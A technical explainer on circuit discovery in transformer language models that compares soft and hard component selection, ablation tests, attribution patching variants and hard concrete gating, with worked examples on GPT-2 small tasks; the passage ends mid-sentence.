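# Methods for identifying sparse circuits in transformers: soft versus hard component selection

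## What a circuit is and what soft and hard selection mean

Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into algorithms a person can follow. A researcher picks one narrow behaviour of a language model, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and looks for a circuit, which is a small set of the model's internal parts that is enough to produce that behaviour. The model is nearly always a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. The parts are attention heads, MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons, which are small feed-forward networks) or the connections between them. A component is any such part that a researcher can keep or remove.

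Finding the first circuits in language models took a great deal of manual inspection. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) breaks that work into three steps and automates the third: choosing a behaviour, with a set of prompts and a score; deciding how finely to divide the model; and removing parts for as long as the model still shows the behaviour. Several later methods use training to do the third step, and they fall into two families. Hard selection decides whether each component is in or out of the circuit. Soft selection first learns a number between 0 and 1 for how much of each component's signal to let through, then uses these numbers to produce a list of components.

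### The transformer as a graph

A transformer first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, its embedding. A stack of alternating attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, then processes these vectors. Circuits can be defined because each layer adds its output to a shared running total instead of overwriting earlier results. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection, and at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and every earlier output.

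Attention layers divide further into heads that run in parallel. Textbooks usually describe the layer as concatenating the heads' results and multiplying them by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding up the products, so one can treat each head as a separate unit. Heads move information from one token position to another, while an MLP processes each position separately.

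Write $y_0$ for the embedding, $y_j$ for the output of unit $j$ and $f_i$ for the computation that unit $i$ performs. Then, as Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put it,

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\Big).$$

Each term in the sum is a connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$. If we draw the units as nodes and the connections as arrows, called edges, the transformer becomes a graph that runs from the input tokens to the final prediction. Edges join distant layers as well as neighbouring ones, because a unit's output stays in the sum after the unit adds it.

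Most of the research uses GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The number of edges depends on how one draws the graph. Commonly, each head has three separate inputs. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. A head in the last layer then has 144 possible sources for each input (the embedding and the 143 heads and MLPs in the layers below), or 432 incoming edges. All the heads together have 31,320 incoming edges, the MLPs have 1,014, and the final output has 157. The total is 32,491, the figure that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) give in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Larger models have far more edges. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million in CodeLlama-13B.

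Edges are hard to cut in an ordinary transformer because it stores only the running total of its units' outputs, with no separate connection between any two units. Bhaskar and colleagues work around this by keeping a list of all earlier outputs and summing them separately for each unit that reads them, which uses more memory.

Researchers can also use other graphs, and a circuit's size means little without knowing which graph they used. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked with heads at particular token positions and found a circuit of 26 heads. Conmy and colleagues reported 68 edges for a different behaviour in the same model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, use a finer graph whose nodes are single neurons and channels and whose edges are the nonzero weights between them.

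### The selection problem

Let $\mathcal{G}$ be all the components of the model and $\mathcal{C}$ the subset one proposes as the circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues state the task as

$$\arg\min_{\mathcal{C}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})\in\mathcal{T}}\Big[D\big(p_{\mathcal{G}}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathcal{C}}(y\mid x,\tilde{x})\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1-\frac{|\mathcal{C}|}{|\mathcal{G}|}\ge c.$$

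Here $x$ is a prompt from the task $\mathcal{T}$, and $\tilde{x}$ is a counterfactual prompt, a minimally changed version that calls for a different answer. The full model's next-token prediction is $p_{\mathcal{G}}$, and $p_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the prediction when only the circuit works normally and signals from $\tilde{x}$ replace those in the rest of the model. $D$ measures how much the two predictions differ. The constraint sets the sparsity, which is the share of components left out. With $c = 0.99$, at most one component in a hundred may stay.

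The formula can be used for either soft or hard selection. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu et al., 2025), the main example of soft selection, starts from nearly the same one. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) replaces the size constraint with a penalty on size in the loss, so including a component is worthwhile only if it lowers the divergence by more than the added penalty. The researcher then chooses the penalty per component instead of a maximum circuit size, and the size results from the optimization.

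Trying every subset of components would solve the problem exactly, but there are far too many to try. The 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small have $2^{156}$ subsets, or about $9 \times 10^{46}$. For the 32,491 edges, the number of subsets has 9,781 digits. Even if we knew the circuit contained exactly 26 of the 144 heads, there would be about $3 \times 10^{28}$ subsets to check, which would take close to a trillion years at a billion per second.

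Components interact, so testing each one separately can miss some that matter, although it would take only 156 trials for the heads and MLPs, or 32,491 for the edges. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output only after the experimenter knocks out the heads that normally do so. When everything else is intact, such a backup head appears to have no effect. Because a component's importance depends on which others are still present, every workable method is an approximation.

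### Two test tasks

Two small tasks recur throughout the literature, largely because researchers had already worked out circuits for them by hand in GPT-2 small and can compare the results of automated methods with those circuits.

In indirect object identification (IOI), the prompt is a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". Wang and colleagues describe a simple procedure that would give this answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The counterfactual prompt keeps the sentence but changes the names so that they no longer indicate "Mary", and researchers do this in different ways. Wang and colleagues replace the names with three unrelated random ones. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov change only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", after which Mary and John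 are about equally likely. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer.

The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw number a model gives a possible next token before it converts these numbers to probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for the full model over 100,000 examples. A difference of 3.56 means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John".

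The Greater-Than task comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit ending above 32 is right. The counterfactual prompt changes the start year to 1701. A component that normally favours years after the start year will then favour everything after 01, wrong answers included, which makes the damage easy to detect. The score is the probability difference,

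$$\sum_{y>\mathrm{YY}} p_y - \sum_{y\le \mathrm{YY}} p_y,$$

where YY stands for the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ for the probability of ending $y$. It runs from −1 to 1, and the full model averages 0.817. Greater-Than differs from IOI in having many right answers, so a circuit can score well while spreading its probability over the valid years quite differently from the full model.

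KL divergence catches that kind of mismatch. For the full model's distribution $p$ and the circuit's distribution $q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero only when the two agree on every token, and which grows fastest when the circuit gives little probability to tokens that the full model favours. It needs no list of right and wrong answers, so it works for any task.

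Task scores and KL divergence can rank circuits differently. GPT-2 small contains heads that lower the logit of the right name in IOI. Wang and colleagues call them Negative Name Movers and suggest that they might hedge the model's predictions. A circuit without them can exceed the full model's logit difference of 3.56, which makes it better at the task than the model it is supposed to explain. Bian and colleagues nonetheless treat a larger logit difference as better. Hanna and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, want the circuit's score to be close to the full model's, which is the more sensible standard if the aim is to explain the model.

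### Ablation and replacement values

To find out what a model does without a component, one runs it with the component's signal replaced by something else. This is ablation. Something has to go in the gap, since later layers go on reading from the stream regardless, and researchers have used several kinds of replacement value:

- **Zero:** the number 0 in place of every entry in the signal.
- **Mean:** the component's average activation over some reference set of prompts.
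- **An activation from another prompt:** the component's signal on a prompt drawn at random, or on the matching counterfactual prompt.
- **Noise:** random values from a Gaussian distribution, which the experimenter mixes into the signal or puts in its place.
- **A learned constant:** one fixed value that training has tuned to disturb the output as little as possible.

The choice of replacement affects how much damage an ablation appears to do, and therefore which components look important. Li and Janson call an ablation total when the replacement carries no information about the current prompt. A counterfactual prompt shares most of its words with the original, so a replacement taken from it gives only partial ablation.

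### Soft and hard selection

Now attach a gate to every edge, a number $z$ from 0 to 1 that sets how much of the original signal passes. In place of $y_j$, unit $i$ receives

$$z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j,$$

where $\tilde{y}_j$ is the replacement value. At $z = 1$ the edge is intact and at $z = 0$ it is ablated. The same formula works for whole heads, with one gate on each head's output. For testing a finished circuit those two settings are all one needs. Training is harder, because gradient descent improves a number by small steps and an on-off switch has no small steps to offer. At $z = 0.5$ there is a slope to follow, but the unit then receives an even blend of two signals, which is neither what the full model would pass on nor what the finished circuit will.

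"Soft" and "hard" tend to bundle together three decisions that are better kept apart: what values a gate may take during training, what stands in for the part that is gated off, and how the final list is read off. Three methods that learn gates show how the answers combine:

| Method | Gate during training | Replacement value during training | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning in Gao and colleagues | exactly 0 or 1 | mean | the gates themselves |
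| Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues | random; 0, 1 or in between | counterfactual activation | gates above a cutoff such as 0.5 |
| IBCircuit, Bian and colleagues | always between 0 and 1 | Gaussian noise | at most the *k* highest gates |

Hard and soft selection differ in the values their gates take. In hard selection the gates are exactly 0 or 1, or training drives them there. Gao and colleagues give each node a trainable number and use a step function to turn it into 0 or 1, so every run of the model is a run of a real subnetwork. Because a step function has no usable slope, they compute the gradient with the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Edge Pruning draws its gates at random from the hard concrete distribution, which produces exact zeros and ones with positive probability and fractions the rest of the time, and training shifts these probabilities. A soft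 method such as IBCircuit uses the sigmoid itself as the gate, $\lambda_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\omega_i)$, where $\omega_i$ is a trainable number. A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so during training every head is partly present and partly replaced by noise.

The choice of replacement value is separate from the choice between soft and hard selection, even though soft selection and noise usually appear together. Li and Janson trained circuits with hard concrete gates on the same two tasks under mean, random-prompt, counterfactual and learned-constant ablation in turn. A method can also use different replacement values for training and evaluation. IBCircuit learns its gates with noise whose mean and variance match the component's own activations, but Bian and colleagues evaluate the resulting circuit by replacing the activations of excluded components with those from corrupted prompts.

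Soft and hard methods both end with a list of components, each either in the circuit or out of it. Gao and colleagues' gates are already fully on or off, so they need no conversion. Edge Pruning has to apply a cutoff, but few gates should be near it if training has worked. The cutoff changes much more in IBCircuit. If two heads finish training with gates of 0.60 and 0.55 and the cutoff falls between them, the first returns at full strength and the second disappears, although training treated them almost alike. But IBCircuit's gates also rank the heads, so one training run can supply circuits of 20, 50 or 90 heads. A hard method usually fixes the size through a penalty or a target before training starts, so a different size requires another run.

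Some methods fall between soft and hard selection. *S^3martCirc* (2026) trains fractional coefficients but adds a penalty proportional to $|v(1-v)|$ for each coefficient $v$, which is zero only when $v$ is 0 or 1. This makes it closer to hard selection, since training pushes the coefficients towards 0 or 1, though they may not reach either. DiscoGP, the method in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026), aims for strictly binary masks over weights and edges, and trains them using a Gumbel-sigmoid distribution, a smooth random approximation of a coin toss. The distinction depends on whether training itself must determine which components are in the circuit or can leave that to the cutoff, so a method can use fractional values during training without being soft.

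## Choosing components by testing or scoring them one at a time

Hard selection does not require training. One can ablate each edge in turn and measure the effect, or estimate that effect with gradients, and then keep the edges with the largest effects. Learned masks are worth the extra work only if they improve on these simpler methods.

### Testing edges in order

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the main algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, needs a set of prompts, matching counterfactual prompts and a threshold $\tau$.

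1. Take the whole graph $\mathcal{G}$ as the first candidate circuit $H$. Run the model on the counterfactual prompts and store every activation.
2. Go to the output node and pick one of the edges that enter it.
3. Replace that edge's signal with the stored counterfactual one, run the model again, and measure the KL divergence from the full model.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than $\tau$, delete the edge from $H$ for good. Otherwise put it back.
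5. Repeat for the node's other edges, then move to the next node, working back towards the input.

Each test compares the circuit with its own previous state, so by the time ACDC reaches the early layers, the model has already lost most of its later connections. Working backwards avoids some tests, because once a head has no outgoing edges left, its inputs can't affect the output and ACDC can remove all its incoming edges too.

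The threshold controls the circuit's size only indirectly. On IOI with $\tau = 0.0575$, ACDC kept nine heads, all among the 26 in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. It missed the Negative Name Movers, the heads that lower the correct name's logit. ACDC recovered them when Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to about 0.004, but the circuit then had 443 edges and included several heads that the manual analysis had not documented. The threshold also limits only the damage from each deletion, and small losses can add up over roughly 30,000 deletions, so a low $\tau$ doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit.

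The published ACDC algorithm tests each edge once, and each test requires running the model over the prompts. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, so a large model requires millions of tests. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) overstates this growth by describing the computation as exponential in the number of nodes.

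### Scoring all the edges at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP), the method that Syed and colleagues propose, replaces all those runs with an estimate. Let $L$ be the task score, treated as a function of the signal $e$ on one edge, and let $\tilde{e}$ be the counterfactual signal. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(\tilde{e}) \approx L(e) + (\tilde{e}-e)^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}.$$

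The last term estimates how much the score would change if one ablated the edge. On the edge from unit $j$ to unit $i$ the signal is $y_j$, and the replacement is $\tilde{y}_j$. Unit $i$ reads the sum of its incoming signals, so a small change to one of them has the same effect as a small change to the sum. The derivative is therefore the gradient with respect to unit $i$'s input, $\nabla_i L$, and the edge's score is

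$$s_{ji} = (\tilde{y}_j-y_j)^{\top}\,\nabla_i L.$$

Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give all the differences, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Each score is then a dot product. EAP averages the scores over the prompts and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute values, which can include edges that hurt performance as well as edges that help. As with a soft method, one round of scoring gives circuits of every size, but the scores are estimated ablation effects rather than gates, and the model stays intact throughout.

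Edge attribution patching (EAP) cannot use KL divergence from the intact model as its metric. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the intact model is compared with itself, so the gradient is zero and every edge gets a score of zero. EAP has to use a metric such as the logit difference instead.

The top $k$ edges can also form a disconnected graph, because an edge may score well even when no selected edge feeds the head it comes from. Hanna and colleagues instead build the circuit backwards from the output, adding at each step the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. Every node then has a path to the output but may still lack one from the input. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges disappeared entirely once the researchers removed nodes without inputs, because EAP had scored the essential edge from the embedding to the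 first MLP too low.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with the effects of actual ablations in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The match was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the fitted line suggested that EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two. EAP still recovered the circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, and running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept improved the result on the documentation task.

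### Averaging the gradient along a path

The estimate can also be far too small. Suppose an edge carries a single number $a$, and the logit difference is $5\,\sigma(a)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Let $a$ be 6 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Ablating the edge lowers the logit difference from 4.99 to 2.50, a loss of 2.49. But the slope at $a = 6$ is only 0.0123. EAP multiplies this slope by the change of 6 and estimates a loss of 0.07, so an edge responsible for half the logit difference would rank near the bottom.

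This is saturation, and EAP-IG, the method of Hanna and colleagues, is meant to reduce it. The letters IG stand for integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which input tokens matter. Instead of using the gradient at the original prompt alone, EAP-IG blends the embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ different proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients:

$$s_{ji} = (\tilde{y}_j-y_j)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_i L\Big(\tilde{y}_0+\tfrac{k}{m}(y_0-\tilde{y}_0)\Big).$$

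With $m=1$, this method is the same as EAP. If $a$ moves evenly from 0 to 6 in the example, five steps sample the slope at 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6, which raises the predicted loss from 0.07 to 1.74. Blended inputs also make KL divergence usable, because its gradient is no longer zero.

Hanna and colleagues used five steps, which makes EAP-IG five times as slow as EAP, and found that any number above two gave similar circuits. Averaging the gradients at the two ends, with no blends, did about as well on five of their six tasks. EAP-IG's circuits matched or beat EAP's in faithfulness on all six.

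Better estimates do not fully explain this. EAP-IG's scores correlated more closely with true ablation effects (above 0.8 on every task) than EAP's did, but their errors were not consistently smaller, and they ranked the full list of edges less accurately. EAP-IG did better mainly among the top 50 or so edges.

### Correcting for curvature

If the trouble is that a straight line fits a curve badly, one can add the next term of the Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, do this for single components, mostly attention heads. With $M$ for the output score, $a$ for the component's activation and $\delta$ for the change that ablation makes to it, the true effect is

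$$M(a+\delta)-M(a) = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to $a$. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang argue that the second accounts for most of the error, and that it comes from everything downstream of the component. Earlier repairs had looked at curvature close to the component, such as that of a neuron's own activation function. In three model families the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and practically unrelated to it ($r = 0.04$). Correcting with the local value gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

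A second backward pass computes the product $H\delta$ directly, so there is no need to write out $H$. The correction takes about three times as much computation as plain attribution patching. The size of the second term relative to the first also serves as a warning sign. When $\delta$ is large, a single correction may not be enough, so Zhang and Wang also split the change into $K$ steps and correct at each one, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$. In the sigmoid example, the curve at $a=6$ is nearly straight as well as nearly flat, so one correction raises the predicted loss only from 0.07 to 0.29. Five steps raise it to 2.44, against a true loss of 2.49.

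They tested the method on models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters and compared its estimates with the effects of real ablations. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
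| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. For factual recall, even five steps leave most of the error. The last two rows also use an unusual ablation that replaces one early token with a random word, so they are less directly relevant to the counterfactual prompts that circuit researchers normally use.

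A circuit depends on which components are selected, and here the gains are smaller. One head in GPT-2 small, which detects repeated names in IOI, ranks 7th of 144 by true effect. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, and a single correction moves it up to 12th. But attribution patching already had 95% of the true top 20 heads on this task, and the correction barely changed the agreement between the full rankings. On Greater-Than, the five-step version raised the overlap with the true top five from 70% to 83%. Circuits built from five-step scores also did better than those from EAP and EAP-IG in five of six benchmark settings.

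Integrated gradients can reach similar accuracy if one moves a single head along the path and holds the others fixed. With equal compute per head, Zhang and Wang found no significant difference on seven of nine tasks and a small advantage for their method on the other two. They claim their method is much faster on big models, where they estimate that the path method takes about 25 GPU-days per task. However, as they describe it, the fast version of their method takes every head's correction from one product computed for all heads together. This seems to mix in interactions between heads that the formula leaves out, so it is unclear whether the fast version matches the formula.

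### Redundant components

Even perfect estimates of each component's effect would not be enough to determine which components belong in the circuit. Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from the true effect of ablating each edge. On IOI, these circuits exceeded 80% of the full model's performance, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60%. But on a task that involved naming a word's category, the circuits built from true effects were less faithful than those from EAP-IG with KL divergence.

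The exact score answers a narrow question: what happens if this edge goes and everything else stays? Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which that question has a misleading answer. Two heads output $x$ and $y$, each equal to 1, and an MLP computes

$$1-\max(0,\;1-x-y).$$

With heads $x$ and $y$ both intact, the result is 1. It stays 1 if either head is set to 0, because the other is enough, and falls to 0 only if both are set to 0. Each head therefore has an effect of exactly zero when tested alone, so a method that drops every component with no effect will drop both and destroy the behaviour.

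Gradients do no better, because the function is flat in every direction at $x=y=1$. EAP therefore gives both heads a score of zero, and the second-order correction adds zero. EAP-IG is a partial exception. If blending the prompts lowers $x$ and $y$ together, the path passes through the region where the MLP responds, and with five steps each head gets a score of 0.4. Moving everything at once makes EAP-IG a poor estimate of what one head does alone, but it helps with this pair, and it may partly explain why EAP-IG finds more faithful circuits without more accurate scores.

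ACDC handles the pair differently because its deletions are permanent. Ablating the first head doesn't change the output, so ACDC deletes it. Ablating the second head then ruins the output because no substitute remains, so ACDC keeps it. Conmy and colleagues observed this on the toy model, whereas an older gradient score for pruning heads discarded both. ACDC's circuit reproduces the output, so it would pass a faithfulness test, but it contains only half the mechanism, and which half depends on the order of the tests. Order also mattered in a trained two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, where Conmy and colleagues got better circuits by testing the heads of each layer in increasing order than in their usual decreasing order.

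The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a less clear-cut case of the same problem. Testing one head at a time undervalues them, and it also undervalues the main heads, because the backups partly make up for a main head when it is ablated.

Testing pairs would expose the two heads in the toy model. Zhang and Wang's expansion has a term for each pair of components, but they leave these terms out because the number of products needed to measure them all grows with the square of the number of components. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, which is manageable, but its edges form about 528 million. Testing pairs would also miss three heads that can each do the job alone, because ablating any two of them still changes nothing.

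## Learning on-or-off masks by gradient descent

Ablation tests and attribution scores mostly treat components one at a time, so they struggle with components that can replace each other. Mask learning gives every component a gate and trains all the gates together, so each gate's gradient depends on which other components are on. In Conmy and colleagues' toy transformer, either of two heads can produce the right output alone, so neither has any effect while both are present. Mask training sometimes turns one of them off, and the gradient then clearly favors keeping the other. Training would still tend to keep only one of the pair, since the second makes the circuit larger without improving the output.

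### Why an on-or-off choice has no useful gradient

Gradient descent adjusts a parameter based on how the loss responds to a small change in it. Suppose a step function sets the gate to 0 if a trainable number is negative and 1 if it is positive. A small change in the number almost never changes the gate, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

One can allow fractional gates and penalize their sum (an $L_1$ penalty), but rounding the trained gates to on or off can then remove heads that the output depends on. In the toy transformer, the MLP computes $1-\max(0,1-x-y)$ from the head outputs $x$ and $y$, which are normally both 1. With both gates at 0.5, each head outputs 0.5 and the MLP still outputs 1. The gates sum to 1, just as they would with one head fully on and the other off, so the penalty doesn't favour either solution. But keeping only gates above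 0.5 removes both heads, and the output drops to 0. Li and Janson argue more generally that gates trained directly tend to get stuck at whatever fraction gives the best output.

An $L_0$ penalty counts the gates that are not zero. It is 2 for the half-open pair and 1 for the single head, so it correctly favors the single head, and it doesn't shrink the gates that stay open. But the count, like a step function, has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly.

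Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, faced this problem when they wanted to train networks with many weights at exactly zero. Their starting point was to make each gate random and train its probability. If gate $k$ is on with probability $\pi_k$, the expected loss changes smoothly with $\pi_k$, even though every single draw is 0 or 1. Its derivative is

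$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \pi_k} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(z_k=1)-L(z_k=0)\big],$$

the average effect of having the component, over random choices of all the others. This is very nearly what a circuit researcher wants to know. Measuring it directly takes two runs of the model per component, though, and would have to be repeated as the probabilities change.

Louizos and colleagues consider three cheaper estimates and find a drawback in each:

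- **REINFORCE** runs the model with random gates and uses the resulting loss to update every gate. It is correct on average but very noisy, because each gate's update also reflects the luck of all the other draws. Li and Janson report poor results from a similar estimator on circuits, where most of the variance in an edge's updates came from which other edges the draw happened to include.
- **The straight-through estimator** uses the step function when running the model and ignores it when computing the gradient. This gives a usable slope but a biased one.
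- **The concrete distribution** replaces the coin toss with a smooth random number between 0 and 1. Its gradients are fine, but the gate never reaches exactly 0.

### The hard concrete gate

Louizos and colleagues' solution is to stretch the concrete distribution a little past both ends and cut off the excess. One draw of the gate takes four steps:

1. Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute $s=\sigma\big((\log u-\log(1-u)+\log\alpha)/\beta\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $\log\alpha$ is the gate's trainable number and $\beta$ is a fixed temperature.
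3. Stretch the result from the interval (0, 1) to the interval $(\gamma,\zeta)=(-0.1,\,1.1)$ by computing $\bar s = 1.2s-0.1$.
4. Clip it: $z=\min(1,\max(0,\bar s))$.

With $\beta=2/3$ and $\log\alpha=0$, a draw of $u=0.5$ gives $s=0.5$ and a gate of 0.5. A draw of $u=0.3$ gives $s=0.22$ and a gate of 0.16. A draw of $u=0.1$ gives $s=0.036$ and a stretched value of −0.057, which is clipped to a gate of exactly 0.

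Once $u$ is fixed, the gate is a deterministic function of $\log\alpha$, and the gradient can pass through it whenever the stretched value lies between 0 and 1. If the value is clipped, the gradient is zero for that draw, but another draw of $u$ may give a value between 0 and 1. The gate's average over the noise is a smooth function of $\log\alpha$.

The probability that the gate is open also has a simple formula. The stretched value falls to 0 or below when $s\le 1/12$, which happens when the number inside the sigmoid is at most $-\log 11\approx-2.398$. The noise $\log u-\log(1-u)$ has the sigmoid as its cumulative distribution, so

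$$P(z\neq 0)=\sigma\Big(\log\alpha-\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\Big)=\sigma(\log\alpha+2.398\,\beta).$$

By the same reasoning, $P(z=1)=\sigma(\log\alpha-2.398\,\beta)$. At a temperature of 2/3 these formulas give:

| $\log\alpha$ | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 80.2% | 18.8% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 16.8% | 66.4% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 18.8% | 80.2% |

The formula for $P(z\neq0)$ makes the $L_0$ penalty trainable, because summing it over all gates gives the expected number of open gates, which is smooth in every $\log\alpha$. If all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small had $\log\alpha=0$, the expected number would be about 27,000. The training loss is the average task loss plus the expected number of open gates times a trade-off coefficient.

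The temperature $\beta$ controls how close the gate is to binary. As $\beta$ approaches 0, every draw becomes 0 or 1 and the gradient vanishes again. When $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the density is concentrated near the two ends. Training also gets less evidence of whether a component is useful as the component's gate closes. At $\log\alpha=-6$, only 1.2% of draws are above zero, so a nearly removed component is rarely active.

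After training, Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and use $\min(1,\max(0,\,1.2\,\sigma(\log\alpha)-0.1))$ as the final gate. The gate is exactly 0 when $\log\alpha$ is below about −2.4 and 1 when $\log\alpha$ is above about 2.4. Between those values it is a fraction, so circuit methods that use this gate still need a cutoff.

Papers differ in how they write the temperature. Bhaskar and colleagues, describing Edge Pruning, give the sigmoid's input as $\frac1\beta\log\frac{u}{1-u}+\log\alpha$, with $\frac1\beta=\frac23$. Leaving $\log\alpha$ undivided is harmless because it only rescales a trainable number. But this formula multiplies the noise by 2/3, whereas a temperature of 2/3 would multiply it by 3/2. Taken literally, it makes a gate with $\log\alpha=0$ exactly 0 in only 2.7% of draws and exactly 1 in another 2.7%, which would defeat much of the gate's purpose. *The State of Sparsity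 in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) gives the same form as Louizos and colleagues, with the temperature dividing both terms, so the Edge Pruning version is probably a mistake in the write-up.

### From masked weights to masked edges

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, applied these gates to trained language models for probing, which tests whether a model's internal representations contain some linguistic property, such as each word's part of speech. The usual probe is a small network trained on top of the representations, and it may itself learn the task. Their alternative, Subnetwork Probing, adds almost nothing to the model and searches for a part of the model that already does the task.

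They attached hard concrete gates to BERT, an earlier language model from Google, and multiplied its weights by the gates, so a closed gate sets the weights it covers to zero. One gate could cover a single weight, all the weights of a neuron or an entire 768 × 768 matrix. The trade-off coefficient was 0 for the first quarter of training, rose steadily over the next half and then stayed at its maximum, so the gates could respond to the task before the pressure to close began.

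Subnetworks found with gates on neurons were more accurate than a one-layer MLP probe on all three tasks: 93.4% against 90.3% on parts of speech, 86.9% against 76.7% on sentence structure, and 87.9% against 84.8% on recognizing names. Accuracy on the first two tasks was high even with only 72 gates, one per matrix.

Cao and colleagues also ran the probes on BERT with its weights reset to random values, where a good probe ought to do badly. The results are less clear than their summary suggests. With all the weights reset, the subnetwork reached only 31% on names, against 53% for the MLP probe. But on parts of speech it did slightly better than the MLP probe on the random models too, reaching 71.5% with all the weights reset and 87.5% with the word embeddings left intact. Choosing which random weights to keep is itself a way of learning, especially with many gates and a trainable classifier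 on top, as there were here. A learned mask's good performance therefore doesn't by itself show that the original model used those parts for the task.

Conmy and colleagues later moved the gates from weights to the nodes of the transformer graph. Subnetwork Probing is also still used in its original form. For example, *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) trains masks over weights and applies a threshold at the end.

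Edge Pruning puts the gates on edges. Each unit then receives its own mixture of earlier outputs:

$$y_i=f_i\Big(\sum_{j<i}\big[\tilde y_j+z_{ji}\,(y_j-\tilde y_j)\big]\Big),$$

where the sum covers the embedding ($j=0$) and the units upstream of $i$, and $\tilde y_j$ is the value of $y_j$ when the intact model reads the counterfactual prompt. A term equals $y_j$ when its gate is 1 and $\tilde y_j$ when its gate is 0. This is what the separated residual stream, with its list of earlier outputs, makes possible.

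The model's own weights stay fixed, and only the gates learn. At each training step, the method:

1. runs the intact model on the counterfactual prompts and stores the outputs of all its units;
2. draws every gate from its hard concrete distribution;
3. runs the gated model on the original prompts, mixing in the stored outputs;
4. measures the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions and adds the sparsity term;
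5. updates every $\log\alpha$ by gradient descent.

Gates on edges alone did not close fast enough, and training tended to end with too many edges. Bhaskar and colleagues fixed this by adding a gate for each node and multiplying the two, so that an edge from $n_1$ to $n_2$ has the effective gate

$$\tilde z_{(n_1,n_2)}=z_{(n_1,n_2)}\times z_{n_1}.$$

A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, and closing its node gate removes all of them. A node gate cannot restore an edge whose own gate is closed.

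Edge Pruning also replaces the fixed trade-off coefficient with a target. If $s$ is the current sparsity and $t$ the target, the loss includes the Lagrangian term

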